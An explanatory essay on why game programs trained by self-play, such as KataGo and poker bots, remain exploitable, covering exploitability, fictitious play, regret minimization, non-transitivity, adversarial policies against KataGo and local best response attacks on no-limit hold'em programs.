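# Why game programs trained by self-play stay exploitable at superhuman strength

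## Self-play, best responses and exploitability

Self-play trains a program on games against copies of itself, and it has produced Go programs stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. That opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

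Those games date from 2022 and early 2023. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included positions like those it was losing, with partial success. Self-play is much older. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program combined look-ahead with an evaluation learned from games against itself, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon did the same for backgammon with a neural network in the 1990s. The best-known success came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. AlphaGo started from a database of 160,000 expert games (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training.

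In this literature, "superhuman" means stronger than the best people in ordinary games, but not necessarily unbeatable. Stating the difference exactly requires some game theory.

### Values, best responses and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Chess, Go and two-handed poker are examples. A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every situation that can arise, and it may assign probabilities to moves instead of picking a single one. When the first player uses strategy a and the second uses strategy b, we call the first player's average payoff u(a, b), so the second player's is −u(a, b).

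When the opponent's strategy b is fixed, the opponent cannot adapt, and a strategy that does best against b is called a best response to b. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives a procedure for finding one in a game with no hidden information by starting at the finished positions and working backwards, choosing the best move on the first player's turns and averaging over the opponent's known probabilities on the opponent's turns. There is always a best response that plays a single definite move in each situation, so the first player never needs to randomize against a fixed opponent.

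A player who does not know the opponent can look for the strategy whose worst case is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the most the first player can guarantee in this way equals the least to which the second player can hold the first. The common number is the value of the game, v:

v = max over a of [min over b of u(a, b)] = min over b of [max over a of u(a, b)]

An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent. A pair of such strategies, one for each seat, forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone. A player who uses equilibrium strategies in both seats and plays each seat equally often cannot lose on average. This guarantee does not extend far beyond two-player zero-sum games. Schmid gives the example of two drivers at a crossroads, who can crash if each follows a different equilibrium.

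Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee:

exploitability of a = v − min over b of u(a, b)

It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. For a pair of strategies, researchers often report NashConv, the sum of both players' shortfalls:

NashConv(a, b) = [v − min over b′ of u(a, b′)] + [max over a′ of u(a′, b) − v]

The two v's cancel, so one can compute NashConv for a game nobody has solved, provided one can compute the two best responses.

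Papers define "exploitability" differently. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for a single strategy, as above, which is the natural choice when an attacker faces one frozen program. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used software library for game research, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) both define it as NashConv divided by the number of players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the term for NashConv itself. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two even when the play is identical.

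### An example: rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, and the only equilibrium strategy is to choose rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Rock-lover wins | Rock-lover loses | Average per game |
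|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |

The best response to the rock-lover is to always play paper, and the rock-lover's exploitability is 0.25. If two rock-lovers play each other, the NashConv of the pair is 0.5.

Most of the time this weakness would not show. Against an opponent who plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, the rock-lover averages 0.25 × (s − p) per game, so it loses on average only to opponents who play paper more often than scissors. In a club whose members play scissors more often than paper, the rock-lover would have a winning record, while the equilibrium player would average exactly 0, as it does against everyone. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same observation about an opponent who always plays rock: the equilibrium strategy only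 ties, although a child could find the exploit. A player can therefore have excellent results against a given set of opponents and still be easy for others to exploit.

Constant paper is the best response to the rock-lover, but its own exploitability is 1, the worst possible, because constant scissors beats it every time. The rock-lover in turn beats constant scissors, so each of the three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the other. This is called non-transitivity, and KataGo, its trained opponent and the human amateur form the same kind of cycle.

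### How an AlphaZero-style program learns

Most of the Go programs in the literature on exploits follow DeepMind's AlphaZero recipe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position as input and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates the final result, which in Go amounts to a chance of winning.

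The network does not usually choose the move alone. It guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each step on its own side's turn the search picks the move with the highest total of

average value + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

in the version that Wang and colleagues set out for KataGo. Here P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of positions already examined from the current point in the tree onwards, n is the number examined beneath the candidate move, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The other term favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and which the search has so far neglected. On the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule with the sign of the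 values reversed. When the pass reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the value head evaluates it, and the result feeds into the averages above. After a set number of these visits, the program plays a move with a probability that rises with the attention the search gave it.

Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game in this manner, and for each position it stores the distribution of moves that the search produced, π, and the eventual result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

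(z − q)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where q is the value head's estimate, p is the policy head's list of probabilities, and the last term keeps the parameters small. So the value head learns to predict who won, and the policy head learns to reproduce what the search concluded. Since the search usually picks better moves than the policy head alone, the next round of games starts from a better policy head, and the search built on it improves in turn.

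Starting from random play, AlphaZero took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and the finished program won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Plaat attributes much of this speed to the order of the training examples. Both players start as beginners and improve together, so the examples go from easy to hard without anyone having to sort them.

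Self-play training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in a game like Go. Plaat lists devices that keep the games varied, including random noise added to the move probabilities at the root of the search and a high exploration constant. These help, but KataGo's strongest network of 2022 had still trained on only about 57 million games, or roughly 10¹⁰ of Go's approximately 10¹⁷² possible positions, so it has to generalise to the rest.

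The other feature is that the program trains against itself. The search uses the program's own policy head to predict the opponent's moves, which is a fair model when the opponent is a copy but may be a bad one otherwise. AlphaGo Zero replaced its current best player only when a newer version beat it in 55% of games, and AlphaZero dropped that test and updated continually. Nothing in the training loop computes a best response. Wang and colleagues point out that training should still remove exploits that are easy to discover, since the program will tend to come across them while playing itself. Any exploits that remain should therefore be hard to find.

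Search makes programs much stronger. Plaat estimates that it added around 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's best 2022 network played like a weak professional without search, at roughly 2,740 points, and reached about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, when the top human was rated 3,845. They calculated these figures by chaining together results between different programs, which they acknowledge is valid only if strength is transitive. That assumption is probably close enough for games between ordinary strong players, but their own adversary violates it.

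### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points directly next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes it from the board.

Most of the strategy comes from this rule. Suppose a group of stones surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but cannot fill either one, because a stone placed there would have no liberties and the group would still have one in the other eye. Such a group is alive and will stay on the board permanently. A group is generally dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group, or capture the stones around it, even though its stones may remain on the board for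 another hundred moves. Strong players judge whether a group is alive or dead long before any capture, and the death of a large group usually decides the game.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are short and unambiguous enough for a computer to apply. Under these rules, as set out in *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a player scores one point for each of their own stones on the board and one for each empty point from which a path through empty points leads only to their own colour. White receives a few extra points, the komi, to make up for moving second, and a half point in the komi rules out draws. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, so players cannot capture and recapture the same stone for ever.

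Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such step, so a single dead stone left inside otherwise secure territory can stop the owner from scoring any empty point connected to it. Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version that removes enemy stones when an algorithm can prove that the group surrounding them cannot be captured. A program that passes too early under these rules can lose a game that any human referee would have awarded to it, and some of the first exploits in Go worked this way.

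### Why win rate and attack cost stand in for exploitability

KataGo's exploitability cannot be calculated exactly, partly because Go's game tree is too large. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points.

The other obstacle, which would remain on an infinitely fast computer, is that exploitability has no intermediate values for a Go program that always plays the same move in the same position. Go has no dice or hidden cards, and a half-point komi rules out draws, so perfect play guarantees one colour the win. Nobody knows which colour, but suppose it is Black, and count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If the program beats every possible opponent as Black, its exploitability is 0. If any sequence of moves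 beats it, the best response repeats that sequence in every game, and the exploitability is 2. As White, the program would lose to perfect play whatever it did, so its exploitability is 0 by definition.

No program plays Go perfectly, so the exploitability of every Go program is almost certainly the maximum, the same as for a program that resigns on its first move. Schmid, and Timbers and colleagues, make this point about chess. Real programs have some randomness in their search, which slightly blurs the line between zero and maximum exploitability but doesn't make the measure more useful. Poker is different because good play requires randomizing one's choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, and exploitability comes in degrees.

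Researchers can estimate how exploitable a program is by training an attacker against it. With the victim's strategy fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would win. Timbers and colleagues tested their version of this method on small games where the exact answer can be computed. In Leduc poker, a toy game with a tiny deck, the attacker's neural network recovered about 86% of the exact NashConv of a player who moves at random. The method is much slower than exact calculation on small games, taking 150 seconds on a problem that the exact algorithm solves in 30 microseconds, but it can also run on Go, where exact calculation is infeasible.

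An attacker's high win rate proves little by itself, because a stronger player would also win often. Wang and colleagues therefore record the computing power that their adversary uses in training and during play, which excludes the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than its developers did, or letting it search deeper. The difficulty of an attack also distinguishes programs that would have the same exact exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style chess program and attacked it at several stages of its training. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against the versions from 100,000 steps onwards. Each version surely loses to some line of play, but that line had become much harder to find.

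That experiment also shows a weakness of the measure. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their attacker failed because it never won a game by accident and so had nothing to learn from. A better-designed attack might have succeeded with the same resources. A failed attack therefore doesn't establish the minimum resources needed to beat a program, though a successful one does establish a maximum.

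If a new training method that needs little compute produced a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go, Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look instead for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Their adversary easily met this condition. It played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as a non-expert player that tricks KataGo into serious blunders.

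### Exploitable incoherence

An agent is exploitably incoherent when its judgements or choices conflict, given its own goal, and an opponent can trigger the conflict for gain. A Go program's goal is to win, so a likely example is a program that rates a position as almost certainly won, plays on that basis, and a move or two later rates the game as lost, even though a careful look at the board would have revealed everything the opponent then did.

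The known defeats of Go programs may reflect exploitable incoherence of this kind, or they may be plain errors about a hard game. Self-play seems the training method best suited to removing such incoherence, because throughout training the program faces an opponent that improves whenever it does. But it is unclear whether self-play does remove it, or leaves it in lines of play that copies of the same program never explore.

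## What theory says self-play should achieve

In theory, self-play should remove exploits because a program playing itself will come across its own weaknesses. When one copy wins games by exploiting a weakness, training makes the winning moves more likely and lowers the estimated value of the positions that led to the losses, until the weakness is gone. Wang and colleagues add that self-play looks like the same kind of training as training image classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures, which makes the classifiers somewhat harder to fool but takes a lot of computation. They also point out that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium.

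Suppose that in every round each player switches to a best response to the opponent's latest strategy. If the players ever stop changing strategies, each is playing a best response to the other, so they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Schmid gives this argument but points out that the players may never stop changing.

### Fictitious play

In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep switching to the best reply to each other's latest strategy never settle on one. If both start with rock, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The latest strategy is always a single move, with the worst possible exploitability of 1. The average over many rounds does approach the equilibrium of one third each, but this is a coincidence of the game. Schmid gives a game with two moves per player in which the same procedure leads both players to average half and half, although the equilibrium is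 to play one move two thirds of the time.

George Brown proposed a better procedure in a 1949 report and a 1951 paper. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's moves so far. The table shows this for two players who both start with rock and break ties between equally good responses in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Rounds | Both players choose | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Exploitability of latest strategy | Exploitability of average |
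|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 1 | 0.11 |

The latest strategy still cycles and never improves. Each run is two rounds longer than the one before, because the average takes longer to shift. But the average does improve. At the end of each run of scissors, its exploitability is exactly 2/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds and to 0.001 about 440,000.

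Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof is by induction on the size of the game. If every move of both players is a best response at some point during a long stretch of play, the running totals for the different moves must lie close together, which keeps the players near equilibrium. Otherwise some move is never a best response during the stretch, and the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds. Berger notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version differs from the modern textbook one in the order of the players' updates. Robinson's proof works whether they update together or in turn.

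But convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in the table. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), Lazarsfeld and colleagues have proved this for a generalization of rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture is false in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives games with a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. The game for k = 10 has 116 moves per player, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

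### From low regret to equilibrium

Regret gives a more practical route to the same result. A player's average regret after T rounds is how much more per round the player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, against the moves the opponent actually made. If the players used strategies aₜ and bₜ in round t, their average regrets are

R₁ = max over a′ of (1/T) Σ [u(a′, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

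R₂ = max over b′ of (1/T) Σ [u(aₜ, bₜ) − u(aₜ, b′)]

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. What a′ earns on average against b₁, b₂ and so on is the same as what it earns against the opponent's average strategy, b̄. The sum is therefore

R₁ + R₂ = max over a′ of u(a′, b̄) − min over b′ of u(ā, b′) = NashConv(ā, b̄)

So if both players' average regrets are below ε, the NashConv of their average strategies is below 2ε, and neither average strategy is exploitable by more than 2ε. The argument applies only to the averages, and the final round's strategies may be as bad as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

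Players still need a method that drives regret towards zero against any opponent. Always choosing the move with the best record fails because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the next move, and Schmid notes that any successful method has to randomize. Regret matching works by choosing each move with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring moves whose regret is negative. After both players open with rock, only paper has positive regret, so they play paper next. After both play paper twice, paper and scissors have equal regret, so each player chooses between them with equal probability.

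Poker has far too many complete strategies for anyone to track the regret of each. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, got round this with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the basis of later poker programs. CFR works on one information set at a time, meaning one set of situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals that give the player the same cards. For each move there, it calculates how much better the player would have done by choosing that move, assuming the player had tried to reach that point. It weights the answer by the probability that chance and the opponent would have allowed this. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. A program can therefore run regret matching at each one independently,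 and its overall average regret after T rounds is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| is the player's number of information sets and |A| is the largest number of moves available at any of them.

This bound is very pessimistic. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR for two billion rounds on a simplified form of poker with 57 million information sets. For that run, the formula gives a bound more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, which guarantees nothing, but the resulting strategy was exploitable within the simplified game by only about two thousandths of a small bet per hand. They also derived a tighter bound specific to poker.

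### Where AlphaZero-style training departs from the theorems

Both theorems are about average strategies, but AlphaZero-style training outputs its latest network. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy can be easy to exploit even when the average is optimal. The difference matters less directly in Go, because a game without hidden information always has an optimal strategy that plays one definite move in each position. Schmid shows that best responses to the latest opponent lead to optimal play in such games, provided that each response is also optimal in positions the current opponent never enters.

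Without that condition, the players can cycle even in a tiny game. Suppose the first player opens left or right, and the second player has a winning reply to each. A best response to a first player who always opens left must answer left correctly, but it may blunder against right, since right never comes up. Once the first player switches to right, the second player learns the correct reply there and may forget the reply to left, and the first player then switches back. Fictitious play prevents this cycle from continuing because both openings stay in the average, so a best response has to handle both. A program that trains only against its current self lacks this protection in positions that its current self avoids.

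CFR's guarantee also depends on covering the whole game, because its bound adds up regret over every information set. In the poker experiment, a strategy was already fairly accurate when the program had visited each game state fewer than 2.5 times on average. KataGo's training, by contrast, reached only a tiny fraction of the positions in Go. Most of the others arise only from senseless play, but an attacker can choose to play that way.

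Fictitious play also assumes exact best responses, whereas AlphaZero-style training only nudges the network towards the moves its search preferred against a copy of itself. Smaller steps do not prevent cycling. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) gives the example of a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the payoff is xy. The equilibrium is for both to pick zero, but if both players continuously adjust their numbers in whichever direction currently helps them, they circle zero forever. Each time x changes sign, the player choosing y has to relearn the right response.

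The last difference is how the program stores what it has learned. CFR keeps a separate number for every move at every information set, so correcting one doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, which allows it to play well in positions it has never seen. But its evaluation of an unfamiliar position depends on the resemblances to other positions that it has learned to detect, and further training on common positions can make that evaluation worse. Neither Robinson's theorem nor the CFR bound covers these errors.

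*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) proves a theorem about a training loop closer to AlphaZero's. The loop explores positions, improves its estimates for them and fits a model to the improved estimates. It converges to the equilibrium values if each step meets certain conditions. If a network still loses to a weak player, its training must have violated one of those conditions or been much shorter than the theorem requires.

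### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Another line of theory concerns which games suit self-play. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat whole programs as the strategies. Let φ(x, y) be program x's margin over program y, for instance its probability of winning minus one half. They call a game transitive if every program has a rating f and the margin is the difference in ratings, φ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y). A game is cyclic if every program's margins average zero over all opponents, so wins against some programs are offset by losses to others. They prove that every game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, each program's rating is its average margin over all the programs, including a margin of zero against itself. The cyclic part is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference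 in ratings.

Some early Go results show how this works. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) reports win rates between two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and an older program called Zen. Splitting those figures in the way just described gives:

| Match | Won by first-named | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
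| Value version v. policy version | 70% | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Policy version v. Zen | 100% | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| Zen v. value version | 60% | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.27 |

The cyclic part is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors, and it is large enough to reverse the result the ratings predict in two of the three matches. Elo ratings, fitted to a larger group of programs, mispredicted the same two matches. The programs date from AlphaGo's early days, so the cycle is weak evidence about stronger ones, but it shows that Go is not purely transitive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites similar violations of transitivity in records of human chess.

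Balduzzi and colleagues use "transitive" in a strict sense, to mean that results fit a scale of rating differences. A set of players may contain no cycles and still not fit such a scale, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this is usual in real games. The absence of cycles is what matters for self-play, because self-play trains each new version to beat the last one on the assumption that it will then beat all the earlier ones too. If there are cycles, a program can keep beating its previous version and still end up where it began.

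Researchers cannot rule out cycles by testing a program against a collection of opponents. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, and not scissors, would conclude that rock is the worse strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any program that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed.

### Real games as spinning tops

A year later, several of the same researchers argued that non-transitivity matters less as players improve. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as an upright top, with height representing skill and width the amount of non-transitivity. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, and widest among mediocre players, whose styles beat one another in many different cycles. It narrows again towards perfect play.

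"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has the wide part of the top, a large set of strategies that beat one another in cycles. In the proof, two players spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board, each in an order that encodes an identity number. Both then look up the two numbers in a table fixed in advance, and the player listed as the loser then loses, for example by resigning. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players using these strategies aren't trying to win, so the proof doesn't show how strong players fare against each other.

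The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis supported by experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 players for each of several small games by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds. They computed an equilibrium from the table of results, set aside the strategies in it as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. Clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top. They tested Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but also a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

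The hypothesis predicts that among the best Go programs, results depend mostly on skill, style hardly matters, and cycles are rare and involve few strategies. In the simplest version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A program near the top could then lose only to other programs near the top.

KataGo's losses to an opponent that amateurs can beat don't fit the layered model. In that model, a cycle cannot span more than one layer, so KataGo, its adversary and the amateurs would all have to share a layer, along with every professional who beats the amateurs and loses to KataGo. A layer that wide would be far from the tip. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the expectation that comparisons involving very strong programs are mostly transitive.

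The attacks are consistent with the looser version of the hypothesis. Clusters are ordered only as wholes, so a member of a weak cluster may beat a member of a strong one. "Mostly transitive" also describes play against typical opponents, and a sample of 1,000 players produced by ordinary search would almost certainly not include one trained to beat a single victim. At the tip, the hypothesis is true by definition, because a perfect player never loses a match in which the players swap colours and so cannot be part of a cycle. The attacks do refute the assumption that a program far stronger than any human must be close to that tip. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that non-transitivity may affect learning algorithms much more than people, and cited exploits that human players had found in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

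### Guarantees for a particular network

In rock-paper-scissors, any player who always makes the same choice is fully exploitable, however good the training. Go, however, provably has an unbeatable strategy that plays one definite move in each position. A Go network's exploitable weaknesses therefore come from faults in what it has learned rather than from the game itself.

We cannot use theory to certify that a given network has no exploitable weaknesses. The regret theorem would let us do so if someone could show that the average regret was low, but regret compares the program with the best of all possible strategies, and finding that strategy in Go is as hard as computing an exact best response. Good results against earlier versions, other programs and human professionals bound the regret only with respect to those opponents.

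The theorems are more useful as a guide to where exploits are likely to survive. If both copies of a program avoid some kind of position, neither loses games by misjudging it, so self-play provides no data to correct the error. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has such a blind spot and how much computation it takes to find a way to reach it.

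## How exploitable strong poker programs are

Researchers have come closest to measuring exploitability directly in poker. For one form of Texas hold'em, they can compute an exact best response to a finished program. For a much larger form, they have attacks that show the program can lose at least a certain amount.

Most of this work uses heads-up hold'em, the two-player version. Before the deal, one player puts a forced bet, the big blind, into the pot, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player then gets two private cards. Five public cards follow in three stages: three cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). The players have a round of betting before the flop and after each stage, when they can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

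Bet sizes in limit hold'em are fixed, so a player never has more than three choices, and the game has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. With the 200-big-blind stacks usual in research, no-limit has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, comparable to Go.

Researchers measure winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of 1,000 as big blind and 500 as small blind. Professionals regard 50 mbb as a sizeable winning margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the no-limit program of the same name.

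### Limit hold'em: exact best responses and Cepheus

Computing a best response in poker means choosing one action against all the hands the opponent might hold, since the player can't see the opponent's cards. The calculation weights each hand by the probability that the opponent's known strategy would have made the same bets with it. A program that does this separately for each pair of hands goes through the same betting sequences repeatedly.

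In 2011 Michael Johanson and colleagues made the calculation practical for limit hold'em by organizing it around the public cards and bets, which both players can see. Their algorithm visits each public situation once, tracking the probability of every hand the opponent could hold and finding the best action for all of its own possible hands together. When the betting is over, it sorts the hands by strength and goes through them in order, keeping a running total of the probability of weaker hands, instead of comparing every hand with every other. Since there are 1,326 possible two-card hands, this avoids most of the comparisons.

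Exact figures showed how little match results reveal. Moravčík and colleagues describe the relationship between head-to-head results and exploitability in limit hold'em as indiscernible.

With this calculation, researchers could also tell when they had solved the game. In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin presented Cepheus, a program with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. According to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016), Cepheus took over 900 CPU-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes.

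Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect so small a flaw in a lifetime of play. Imagine someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so one time in twenty bad luck alone would lower the lifetime average by at least

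1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb

The most Cepheus can lose on average is slightly too small for an opponent to be 95% confident of having an advantage, even after a lifetime of perfect play.

Cepheus learned through a form of self-play called CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative accumulated regret to zero, so the program returns to a move as soon as it starts to look good. The finished program plays the strategy from the end of the computation, not the average over all rounds. Since the regret bound covers only averages, the evidence that Cepheus is almost unexploitable comes from the best-response calculation. Self-play can therefore produce a nearly unexploitable strategy for a game that people actually play, at least when the program stores separate numbers for every situation and keeps revisiting all of them.

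### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is far too large for either the exact calculation or a complete table of strategies. The best no-limit entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018, all used CFR to solve a reduced version of the game. They treated each group of similar hands as one hand and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. According to Moravčík and colleagues, this cut the number of situations from 10¹⁶⁰ to around 10¹⁴.

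Lisý and Bowling developed local best response to find out how much the entrants could lose. The method plays ordinary hands of poker against a fixed program, but with access to the probabilities in that program's strategy. It starts each hand by assuming that the opponent is equally likely to hold any two unseen cards. Each time the opponent acts, the method multiplies the probability of each possible pair of cards by the probability that the opponent would take that action with them, then rescales the results to add up to one. This update follows Bayes' rule exactly, without grouping any cards.

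When it is the attacker's turn, the method looks one action ahead. It assumes that after this action the opponent may fold, but that otherwise neither player will bet again. It then deals out all the possible remaining public cards to find w, the probability of winning. Compared with folding, calling is worth

w × pot − (1 − w) × amount owed

and raising by a is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (amount owed + a)]

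where f is the probability that the opponent folds to the raise and w′ is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. The attacker takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is positive.

For example, suppose that on the river the pot holds 10 big blinds and the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. The opponent bets 5 with 60% of its strong hands and 40% of its weak ones, so a bet increases the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 60%. If the attacker can beat only the weak hands, calling is worth 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 big blinds. If the opponent would fold only its weak hands to a raise, raising by 20 is worth 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 25 = −9, so the attacker calls. If the opponent would also fold two thirds of its strong hands, the same raise is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25 = 7, so the attacker raises to exploit the excessive folding.

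The attacker plays legal poker without seeing the opponent's cards, so on average it cannot win more than a best response would. Because the players alternate seats, the value of the game is zero, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

### What the attack won from competition programs

Lisý and Bowling asked the developers of the top three no-limit programs of 2016 to take part, and the developers of two, Slumbot and Act1, could do so in time. They also tested older programs from the University of Alberta, including Hyperborean 2014, and a specially built program that did not group cards. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb per hand, with margins of error between 37 and 152. Where the attacker could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the earlier rounds.

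| Options open to the attacker | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

All three competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand in at least one setting, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the winner of each match among the top three won by less than 24 mbb per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 there, although the attack won more from Slumbot. The attack's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they cannot strictly rank two programs, because a better attack might reverse the order. They do show that two programs can nearly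 tie while both have severe weaknesses. The top entrants all used similar approaches, and none of them searched for the others' mistakes.

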